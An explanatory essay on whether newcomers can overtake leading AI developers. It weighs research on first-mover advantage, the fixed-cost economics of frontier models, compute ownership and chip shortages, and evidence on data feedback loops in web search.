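# Early Movers and Entrants in Machine Learning: Can Newcomers Overtake the Leaders Through Neglected Industries?

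## The question, and the record of companies that were first

First-mover advantage is the benefit a company gets from entering a new market early. In artificial intelligence (AI), a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, moved early and now build the most capable systems. Whether a newcomer can overtake them matters to investors and to anyone who worries about a few companies controlling the technology.

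One argument in the newcomer's favour goes through industries that the leaders ignore. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The leading AI companies concentrate on a few large markets, such as chat assistants and programming tools.
2. Many useful techniques in machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) are public, cheap and simple.
3. Plenty of other industries would gain from those techniques and barely use them.
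4. An entrant, meaning a company new to a market, can therefore win one of these neglected sectors.
5. The revenue, data and skill it collects there let it overtake the leaders.

Parts of this idea have had respectable backing for years. Vanian (2019) reported in *Where A.I.'s Next Big Breakthrough May Come From* that Andrew Ng, who had led large AI projects at Google and its Chinese rival Baidu, expected the next wave of AI in industries where the technology giants have no firm roots, such as manufacturing and agriculture. His claim was about winning those industries, which is narrower than a claim about passing Google in AI generally.

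A smaller example comes from *What should an Einstein-like figure in machine learning do*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. One participant said they had found tricks for training systems on small amounts of data much faster than anyone else. Engineers at the big technology companies were not using the tricks and did not want them, and most hedge funds seemed to do nothing sophisticated enough to need them. So the participant turned to a health problem, using motion sensors to track how much people eat. This is one person's account of their own invention, so it proves little, but it fits the pattern the argument predicts, in which leaders ignore an efficient method and its inventor takes it to an empty niche. The participant did not know whether the tricks brought human-level AI any closer.

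"Overtaking" has two senses. A company can win a sector by selling more or better machine learning to farms or law firms than OpenAI does, or it can pass the leaders in general capability by building a model that beats theirs across most tasks. A company could supply milk forecasts to every dairy in Europe without ever training a model that can write a paragraph. Evidence for the first kind of success is therefore not evidence for the second, and the argument is most likely to fail where it moves from one to the other.

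### Models, training and computing power

A model, in machine learning, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Suppose a farm wants to predict its wheat yield. The simplest useful model is a linear regression:

yield = w₀ + w₁ × rainfall + w₂ × fertiliser

Training means using past harvests to find the values of w₀, w₁ and w₂ that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. A laptop does this in well under a second. Boosted decision trees, another widely used method, add together the outputs of hundreds of small yes-or-no flowcharts, and each new flowchart corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Both methods are simple in the sense of step 2.

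Frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, are also made by adjusting numbers to reduce errors, but on a much larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers connect simple processing units in layers, and that the adjustable numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. The result is a general-purpose model that can summarise a contract, write code and answer a farmer's question about mildew.

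Engineers call running a finished model inference. Each answer uses some computing power, or "compute", which includes the chips and the software and infrastructure around them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The case for newcomers starts with what they can do on a laptop, but it must also explain how they could compete with companies that use a hundred thousand chips.

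### Where an early lead comes from

Until the 1980s, business schools and consultants mostly taught that being first wins. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), a review of existing research by two Stanford scholars, made people ask why. They found three sources of advantage: a lead in technology, early capture of scarce resources, and the cost to customers of switching. Ten years later they added network effects. In a later handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they advise being suspicious of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name the mechanism behind it.

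A technological lead lasts only as long as the company can keep the technology to itself, through patents, secrecy or speed of learning. OpenAI (2020) gave outside developers access to its new models through a "text in, text out" interface, which let customers use the models without receiving the weights.

The first company in a market can claim scarce resources, such as raw materials, good locations and a place in the customer's mind. An AI company might contract for years of chip production or electricity before its rivals need any. But Lieberman (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, judged that such pre-emption seldom confers a large advantage in practice.

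Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. If a hospital has tested one company's assistant, connected it to the hospital's records and taught the staff to use it, it would have to repeat that work for a rival's product.

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. If software makers write add-ons for the most popular AI assistant, and new users choose the assistant with the most add-ons, the leader's advantage grows. But network effects can also hurt a pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which stronger network effects on average shortened the pioneer's survival, though they lengthened it for radical and technologically intense products. One plausible reason is that a pioneer has to guess what people will want from a new kind of platform,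 and a wrong guess is hard to correct.

### What followers gain by waiting

Followers also have advantages, the first being that they can benefit from the pioneer's spending. Lieberman and Montgomery cite older research by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. AI developers can imitate a leader unusually directly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it can help a follower approach the leader but can't by itself put the follower ahead.

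Later entrants also face less uncertainty about which design to use. Early companies in a new industry try many designs, most of them wrong, until the industry converges on one. An AI company starting today knows that nearly all leading models use one architecture, the transformer, and does not have to pay for the experiments that led the industry to it.

The technology or the demand can also shift. For years the most reliable way to improve a model was to make it bigger. Since the start of 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A company whose lead came mainly from the size of its models has lost part of that advantage.

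The last of the follower's advantages is the leader's inertia. Established companies may have money tied up in old equipment, or fear that a new product will reduce sales of an existing one. The engineers who showed little interest in the small-data tricks on LessWrong seem to be an example. But inertia can be rational, because a leader may earn more elsewhere. An AI company with a booming business in coding assistants has good reason to ignore dairy farms until they become a large enough market.

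Whether the advantages of moving first outweigh the disadvantages seems to depend heavily on the pace of change. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013) reviewed the field in *Entry-timing strategies* and found several studies agreeing that rapid technological change makes an early lead very hard to keep, because pioneers get tied to older technology while later entrants start with the new. If they are right, being first should be a disadvantage in AI, where the technology changes quickly.

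Samsung's memory chip business is a counterexample, though, and it looks at least as much like AI. Samsung led one generation of chips after another. It earned high profits early in each generation, when it had few competitors, and spent them on reaching the next one first. Fast change did not hurt Samsung, because the direction of change was predictable and it had those profits to invest. Much of the disagreement about how secure the AI leaders are is over whether frontier models resemble memory chips in this way.

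### Half of the pioneers failed

In the 1980s, the data appeared to show a strong advantage for pioneers. The main source was PIMS, a database of business surveys. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail* gives the average market shares reported from PIMS as around 30% for pioneers, 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants.

Only surviving companies can answer a survey, so the results suffer from survivor bias. If ten companies pioneer ten markets, and eight go bankrupt while the other two each end up with 30% of their market, a researcher who surveys the industry afterwards will find two thriving pioneers and conclude that pioneering leads to success. Faulty memory adds to the bias, because people at a successful company easily come to believe that it was first. In the PIMS data, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in the same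 product category.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, went back to what people had written at the time. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders, using 450 articles and 125 books. They defined the pioneer as the first company to sell in a category. An example in the paper shows why old sources help. In the 1960s, a financial magazine called Howard Johnson's the "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains. Anyone asked to name the pioneer decades later would probably have said McDonald's.

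The study's statistics cover only 36 of the 50 categories, because the other 14, such as soap and flour, are too old for anyone to identify the pioneer. The study also tracked "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed (brand left the category) | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

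On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer, and five years after in categories that began after the Second World War. In those newer categories, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers before Apple.

Survivor bias explains roughly half of the gap between the 30% in the older surveys and the 10% in the table. Golder and Tellis calculated that surviving pioneers held 19% of their markets on average. Only 19 of the 36 pioneers survived, and counting the 17 failures as zero gives 19/36 × 19%, or about 10%. The rest of the gap probably comes from identifying the pioneers correctly.

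The choice of categories does not seem to have biased the result against pioneers. One of the three samples came from a list of brands famous for leading their markets for sixty years. Another consisted of categories with celebrated pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid, and even there two of the seven true pioneers failed.

The comparison with early leaders is much weaker than it looks. Golder and Tellis counted a company as an early leader only if it already led a growing market, which excludes every follower that entered at the same time and failed. They had found that earlier researchers left out failed pioneers, but they then compared their own pioneers with followers chosen for their success. The 47% failure rate among pioneers is solid evidence that being first is dangerous, but the 8% rate among early leaders does not show that coming second is safe.

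### Fairer comparisons

A better test compares pioneers with all early followers, including those that did badly. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, did this for industrial goods. When the new product was a modest improvement on something familiar, 184 pioneers survived at significantly higher rates than 298 early followers, but when it was really new, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers. The second sample is small and could have missed a real difference. Still, it makes sense that pioneers would have less of an advantage with really new products, because they don't know what customers want or whether the technology will work.

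This is moderately good news for a machine-learning entrant. A yield forecast for a farm that already buys forecasts is a modest improvement, so going first with it may well help. A frontier model in 2020 was closer to a really new product.

Survival is also only one measure of success, and the results depend on which measure is used. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) confirmed that pioneers have an advantage with customers, but found an even greater disadvantage in costs. Pioneers in the data earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that, a pattern that doesn't show up in studies of market share alone.

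Another weakness of nearly all this research is that good companies may be more likely to go first, in which case their later success owes little to timing. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, another Purdue dissertation, avoids this problem by studying marijuana shops in Washington State, where a lottery randomised the order in which retailers entered local markets. Entering early gave shops an advantage that lasted four quarters. That figure should not be applied to AI, because shops selling similar goods have little technology to protect. The study does suggest that part of the advantage other studies attribute to early entry comes from the quality of the companies that entered early.

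After nearly four decades, Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He told the UCLA Anderson Review, in *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, that being first is better in some circumstances and that luck matters more than researchers like to admit.

### First in which market?

Every figure above depends on how researchers define each market. Golder and Tellis treated copying machines as a single category, so they counted 3M as the pioneer, for its 1950 Thermofax machine, and Xerox, which entered in 1959, as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they regard as the relevant market. Golder and Tellis reasonably reply to this kind of objection that if researchers may draw categories as narrowly as they like, every successful company will have pioneered something, and no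 evidence could count against the theory.

It is just as hard to tell whether an AI company was a pioneer or a follower. OpenAI (2020) described its interface for developers, released that June, as its first commercial product. OpenAI was decades late to the market for software that processes text, but it has a good claim to have been the first company to sell access to a general-purpose language model. Whether its later success counts as a win for pioneers or for followers depends on which market is used.

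The same ambiguity also weakens the case for the entrant. A start-up that brings yield forecasting to dairy farms is a late follower in machine learning but the pioneer in dairy forecasting. It can take little comfort from the pioneers that lost their markets, because the 47% figure applies to it at least as well as to OpenAI.

### What carries over to AI

The historical record justifies some doubt that the AI leaders will stay ahead. Being first has not, by itself, protected companies for long, and any case that it will protect OpenAI or Google should rest on a specific mechanism. Rivals also seem to arrive quickly. In one study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, the average time before a competitor followed a major new product fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

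The record gives much less support to small newcomers. The companies that took over from pioneers were often large already, as IBM was in personal computers, General Electric in microwave ovens, and Procter & Gamble in diapers. Exceptions include Gillette, which grew with the safety razor. But Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources, which is easier for big companies. Big companies also tend to own the complementary assets, meaning the things besides technology that a company needs in order to earn from it, such as distribution and existing customers. Lieberman similarly thinks a start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche, while giants should wait and then follow fast. A start-up that pioneers a neglected sector should therefore expect giants to follow it.

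The base rates are almost no help in judging whether an entrant can overtake the leaders in general capability. Every study here measures share, profit or survival within one product category. The last step of the entrant's argument requires the winner of a small market to go on to beat the leaders of a larger and technically harder one, and none of the studies tests whether that happened. Google entered internet search years after the pioneers and came to dominate it, but it won by entering that market directly rather than starting in a smaller one.

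AI might also break the pattern in the leaders' favour. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages, and warns that artificial general intelligence may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader turn a head start into lasting dominance. This could happen, for example, if AI systems help to build their successors. Razors and diapers could not do this, so a failure rate calculated from such products is not enough to determine how likely lasting dominance is in AI.

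## Why a few companies make the most capable models

A developer pays the same to train a model whether ten people use it or a hundred million. Economists call this a fixed cost, and it favours whichever company can spread it over the most customers. If training costs F, running the model costs c per customer, and the company has q customers, then

average cost per customer = F/q + c

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on training and $50 a year per customer on running the model. With 10 million customers, its average cost per customer is $200 + $50, or $250 a year. With 100 million, it is $20 + $50, or $70. To cover its costs, the smaller company would have to charge more than three times as much as the larger one would need to charge for an identical product.

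The same reasoning gives the smallest market share on which a company can break even. Let M be what all customers together spend in a year, and m the margin, meaning the fraction of each dollar left after running costs. A company with share s has s × m × M left to pay for training, so it needs

s ≥ F/(mM)

In a $20 billion market with a 50% margin, a company that spends $2 billion on training needs a 20% share, or 2/(0.5 × 20), to recover that spending. The market can therefore support five companies of equal size.

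On these numbers, no company could pay for a frontier model with revenue from one small industry. If dairy farms spent $200 million a year on AI, the required market share would be 2/(0.5 × 0.2) = 20, or twenty times the whole market.

### Why a growing market may not admit more companies

If the market doubles to $40 billion and training still costs $2 billion, the break-even share falls to 10% and the market has room for ten companies. But AI companies choose how much to spend on training. When the market doubles, so does the reward for having the best model, which gives every company a reason to spend more. If the training cost F also doubles, to $4 billion, the break-even share is 4/(0.5 × 40), or 20% again, and there is still room for only five companies.

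The economist John Sutton built a theory of market structure on this difference. A larger market can hold more firms if the fixed cost depends on technology, such as the price of a basic factory. But if rivals raise the fixed cost themselves by spending on research or advertising, they spend more as the market grows, and it can stay concentrated however large it gets.

Escalation only works if extra spending reliably buys something that customers want. AI researchers have found "scaling laws", which let them predict how much a model will improve with more training compute. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that these laws make investment less uncertain. That makes frontier AI look more like Samsung's memory chips, where the direction of progress was predictable. But Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues stress in *Who will provide AI to the world?* that it is still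 unknown how much money the next improvement will be worth. They expect this uncertainty to deter newcomers more than large companies, which can better afford the gamble.

In 2026 the market has grown faster than training costs. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already grown that much by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If margins held steady, the market share a developer needs to break even fell, and the market could support more frontier developers in August than in January. Sutton's theory suggests that the leaders will spend the extra revenue on more compute, and they have started to do so.

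### What a frontier model costs

Outsiders can only estimate what the newest models cost to train. Using Epoch's database, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive known training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Costs have therefore about doubled each year, well below the 3.5-fold annual trend. Missing data may explain the gap, because Epoch has little information on the compute behind closed models since early 2025. In the earlier *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown by a factor of two to three a year for eight years, and expected the largest models to pass a billion dollars by 2027.

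All of these figures understate F because they cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for earlier experiments, for generating synthetic data, and for training models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with less than 10% going to final runs. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from the companies' stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the published models. Final runs made up about 23% and 12% of that spending, respectively. The true fixed cost is therefore roughly four to ten times the cost of the final run.

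This is partly good news for an entrant, because a company that can learn from the leaders which experiments to skip has a much smaller F. If followers save money this way, we would expect them to spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu reasonably avoid concluding much from three companies.

The running cost c also matters more for AI than for ordinary software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and serving users. AI has economies of scale, but a company with twice the customers also needs many more chips to serve them.

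Anthropic's accounts show the fixed cost spreading over more customers. In December 2025 the company projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for that year, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that it made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, not counting stock pay and some other non-cash items. Its costs kept rising, but its revenue grew faster. Between July and September 2026 it paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

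### Talent, scope and the risk of tipping

Korinek and Vipra identify three inputs that a frontier developer needs: compute, data and talent. Companies such as Google and Meta have an advantage in data because they own large private collections. Talent and compute reinforce each other. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, so laboratories use their chips to recruit them. A newcomer usually has to pay people extra to leave a market leader. Meta tried this in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages.

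Korinek and Vipra also stress economies of scope, which exist when one company can supply several products more cheaply than separate companies could. The same model can edit a report, plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, and adapting it to a new industry costs far less than training it did. This is bad for an entrant in a neglected sector because OpenAI, having already recovered F elsewhere, could sell to dairy farms for little more than the cost of adapting its model.

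Their main worry is that the market will "tip", meaning that one or a few companies will take nearly all of it. This happened in many digital platform markets in the 2000s. A first mover attracted many entrants, everyone lost money for years, and the few survivors went on to earn monopoly profits. Frontier AI has the same economies of scale and scope, and its users also tend to stay with products they know. Its network effects are weaker, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.

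The same paper contains the best evidence against tipping. In November 2024, users comparing two answers without knowing which model wrote them would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55% of the time, and to fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58%. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with interchangeable products undercut one another until the price only just covers running costs. The market also looked open to anyone with enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three.

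These developments seem to have changed Vipra and Korinek's minds somewhat. A year earlier, when GPT-4 had no equal, their *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) described a strong tendency towards concentration and discussed regulating the leading developers like public utilities. The later paper treats concentration as a risk for the future.

 

However, a price war can drive companies out, so low prices do not prove that the market will stay open. In the worked example, cutting the margin from 50% to 25% doubles the market share a company needs to break even, from 20% to 40%. That leaves room for two companies instead of five, and at a margin of zero no company recovers its training costs.

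The leaders do not seem to be forced to sell at cost now. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Part of that rise comes from spreading the cost of training over more customers, but a company in that position could hardly have managed it.

### Who owns the computing power

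Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three quarters of Google's share to chips the company designed itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers, so chip ownership doesn't show how much computing power each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers each used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

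| Developer | Compute used (million H100s) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Own data centres |

Compute is necessary for a frontier model but not sufficient, and the ranking of companies by compute does not match the quality of their models. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up in 2026. SpaceXAI later rented an entire data centre to Anthropic, its competitor.

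Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to a tally of the companies' own reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest $720–740 billion over the full year, nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Even these companies may be nearing a limit, since Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash in that quarter than their businesses brought in.

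A developer that rents compute avoids the cost of building its own, but it depends on companies with their own interests. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic's prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Korinek and Vipra had a similar fear about Microsoft when it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon, so the worst version of that fear has not come true.

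Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, though published totals vary with what the writer counts. Forlini puts the total at $542–567 billion, Tully at $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must pay about 70% of Tully's total whether or not it uses the capacity. Such contracts can deter newcomers, because a company that has to pay for its chips anyway will keep selling at almost any price that covers its other costs. They also make the leader financially vulnerable if demand is lower than expected.

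### How chips ration entry

Companies need more than money to build the most capable models, because there are not enough chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Building a one-gigawatt data centre instead of renting takes about two years and requires around $38 billion up front. Microsoft lowered its 2026 investment forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

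In a shortage, suppliers tend to serve customers who order early and in bulk. According to Nvidia's investor disclosures, cited by Epoch AI, its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. An entrant that raised a few billion dollars today would be bidding for the remaining supply.

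Still, a stock of chips quickly loses its value as a barrier. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so everything installed before that year made up only a third of the total by year-end. Lieberman doubts that pre-emption often confers a large advantage. That doubt may apply to the chips a company already has, but it applies less to contracts for chips not yet made.

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia and AMD have designed weaker versions to comply. One of them, the H800, matches the H100's peak speed but moves data between chips more slowly, which matters when thousands of chips train one model. Chinese developers can also buy from Huawei or rent capacity abroad. Some controlled chips are smuggled into China, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves these out of its estimates.

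The effect of the controls is hard to separate from the effect of having less money. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent around $140–220 million on research compute in a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, and would have been far behind under any trade policy. Yet Z.ai makes the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and that model is only six to seven months behind the best closed models. The controls make entry harder for Chinese companies but have not shut them out.

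### Concentration of compute, revenue and capability

Ownership of compute is highly concentrated and becoming more so. Use is less concentrated, though that could change quickly. The five developers in the table probably used under half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15–20%. Epoch calculates, as an illustration, that if two companies with a 20% share grew their compute a third faster than the world did, they would have about 80% within five years. Chip production might well limit their growth before then.

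Revenue is also concentrated, but no longer in sales of one company's models. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, both selling OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI. Anthropic's revenue has since nearly caught up with OpenAI's. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Capability is the least concentrated of the three, at least among models the public can use. Several companies have held the top position since 2023, and followers have stayed within months of the leader. But the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released, so public rankings understate some leads. A company can benefit from an unreleased model by letting its researchers use it to build the next one.

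## Whether user data keep a leader ahead

An AI company uses its customers' data to improve its product, and the better product attracts more customers, who supply more data. Economists have studied this data feedback loop most closely in web search. According to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), antitrust authorities blame the loop for part of Google's dominance, while Google replies that extra data bring only modest gains. If the authorities are right, the loop works against newcomers wherever a leader already exists, but it would also protect a newcomer that reached a neglected sector first.

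### Where the loop can break

The loop gives a company an advantage only if usage produces data that rivals can't easily get elsewhere. *Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of VAAK, a Tokyo start-up whose software spots shoplifters. VAAK acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video to train it, but other start-ups can get similar footage. Data can also go out of date faster than a company collects them, and then a large archive is worth little.

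The data also have to improve something that customers care about. A smart TV can record everything its owners watch, but people choose a TV for its picture quality and screen size, so better recommendations sell few TVs. Some products quickly collect all the data they need. Nest made the first smart thermostat, but a thermostat can soon predict what temperature its owner likes, and Nest now faces serious competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

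Even an improvement may not bring in customers. Rivals can copy a new feature they can see without having the data behind it, though they would find it much harder to copy a call centre that has learned from customer feedback which staff should take the difficult calls. And people who use a competing product may never notice the improvement.

### What ten times the data is worth

A common way to describe how a model improves with data is the curve

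error(n) = e₀ + c × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of examples, e₀ is the error that remains however much data the company collects, and c sets the size of the error that data can remove. The exponent b sets how quickly that removable error falls as n grows. Ten times as much data divides it by 10^b.

Suppose an entrant has 10,000 examples and an error rate of 10%, of which 5 percentage points are removable. The leader has 100,000 examples. If b is 0.5, the leader's removable error is 5/3.2, or about 1.6 points, and its total error is 6.6%. If b is 0.1, its removable error is 5/1.26, or about 4 points, and its total error is 9%. The table shows how the leader's advantage changes as both companies grow and the leader continues to have ten times as much data.

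| Entrant's examples | Leader's examples | Leader's advantage if b = 0.5 | Leader's advantage if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 million | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

The faster user data remove errors, the larger the leader's advantage is at first, but the sooner it shrinks.

An entrant can also make up for missing data with a better method. To offset the leader's tenfold data advantage, the method has to cut c by 21% if b is 0.1, or by 68% if b is 0.5.

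Customers pay for usefulness, though, which the curve does not measure. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Mobileye, whose systems warn drivers of collisions. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% takes far more driving data than reaching 90%, and reaching 99.99% takes more still, but the last fraction of a percent may make the system safe enough to use. A gap of 0.3 points would hardly matter in a film recommender, but in collision warning it could decide which system a carmaker buys.

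### When an entrant with less data can win

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price over an unlimited number of periods. In each period, a company's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any customer data and f(N) is the value the company has added by learning from N earlier periods of sales. The company with the better offer wins all the customers in that period and learns from them.

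A company will sell at a loss today if the data it gains will earn the money back later. Taking this into account, Hagiu and Wright show that the entrant wins if

Σ δᵗ [s_E + f_E(N_E + t)] ≥ Σ δᵗ [s_I + f_I(N_I + t)]

where the sums run over all future periods t = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a dollar next period is worth today. In other words, the winner is the company that would create more value if it served everyone from now on.

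Suppose the two products are equally good without data. The incumbent has learned all it can, and this learning adds $5 of value per customer each year. The entrant has a better algorithm but no data, so learning adds nothing in its first year, $4 in its second and $8 in every later year. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the entrant's learning is worth a total of $68.40 per customer and the incumbent's is worth $50, so the entrant wins. If δ is 0.5, the entrant's total is $6 and the incumbent's is $10, so the incumbent wins. The entrant therefore needs patient investors as well as a better algorithm, because it has to sell at a loss until it has learned enough.

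If both companies learn equally well, the incumbent's lead grows with every period it wins, and the entrant can only win with a product that is better to begin with. General progress in machine learning can help either company. If neither has enough data for it to be useful yet, a technique that needs less data helps the incumbent, because its head start becomes useful sooner. Once both are improving, a technique that lets them finish learning sooner helps the entrant, because the incumbent keeps its lead for less time.

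The model leaves out fixed costs, which matter a great deal for frontier AI. Hagiu and Wright suggest that companies might cover them with money from other parts of their business, which makes their entrant look more like Google moving into chatbots than like a start-up.

### Learning about everyone and learning about one customer

Google Maps learns across users, because data from each driver's phone help predict traffic for all the others. A thermostat mostly learns about one household. This learning within users gives the household a reason to keep its thermostat, because a new one would have to start learning again, but it doesn't help the manufacturer sell thermostats to other households.

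In the model, the same condition determines the winner whether companies learn across users or about each customer separately, but the winner earns more from learning across users. When a company learns about each customer separately, far-sighted customers realise they will become tied to it, so it has to offer them a better price at the start.

An incumbent is safest when it learns both from its users as a group and from each user individually. A search engine, for example, can use what millions of people clicked on and what one person usually looks for. Each user then has a reason to choose the search engine they expect others to choose, even if the service is free and switching takes one click. The shared expectation that the incumbent will stay ahead can itself help keep it ahead. But in a policy article that followed *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects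 from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones.

### Do more data improve search results?

Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept its search logs from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) reasoned that if the results got worse, more people would go straight from them to another search page and try again. They used UK web traffic to compare the search engine that had changed its policy with its competitors, and found no detectable change in how often people did this. They also found no detectable change when Yahoo went back up to 18 months in 2011.

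This evidence against the loop is weaker than it first appears. The new policies mostly removed identifying details such as internet addresses, so the companies may still have known which results people clicked on. The estimate for Yahoo's cut is also too imprecise to rule out a rise of about a quarter in repeat searches. Most importantly, the study tests the value of old data, whereas Google's advantage over Bing is that it has more users now.

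Studies of individual queries do find that data help. Schäfer and Sapi's *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020) found that Yahoo's results for a search term improved as more people searched for it. A later version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), found that Yahoo learned more efficiently across users when it had more data about each one, which supports the idea that learning across users and learning about each user strengthen each other. According to Allcott and colleagues, the Yahoo results imply that going from 1 search to 5,000 raises the share of people who click on the top result by 3–5 percentage points.

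Popular queries may be easier to answer, so the ideal test would change only the amount of data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, came close to this with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries through the same algorithm with 12 different amounts of its past user data, from 0.1% to 100%. Human assessors then rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing for a sample of 493 queries, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

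In an experiment with the search engine Cliqz, results for popular queries stopped improving at about 20% of its data and were about as good as Google's. Results for rare queries were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, and Cliqz saw a typical one about once a week. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

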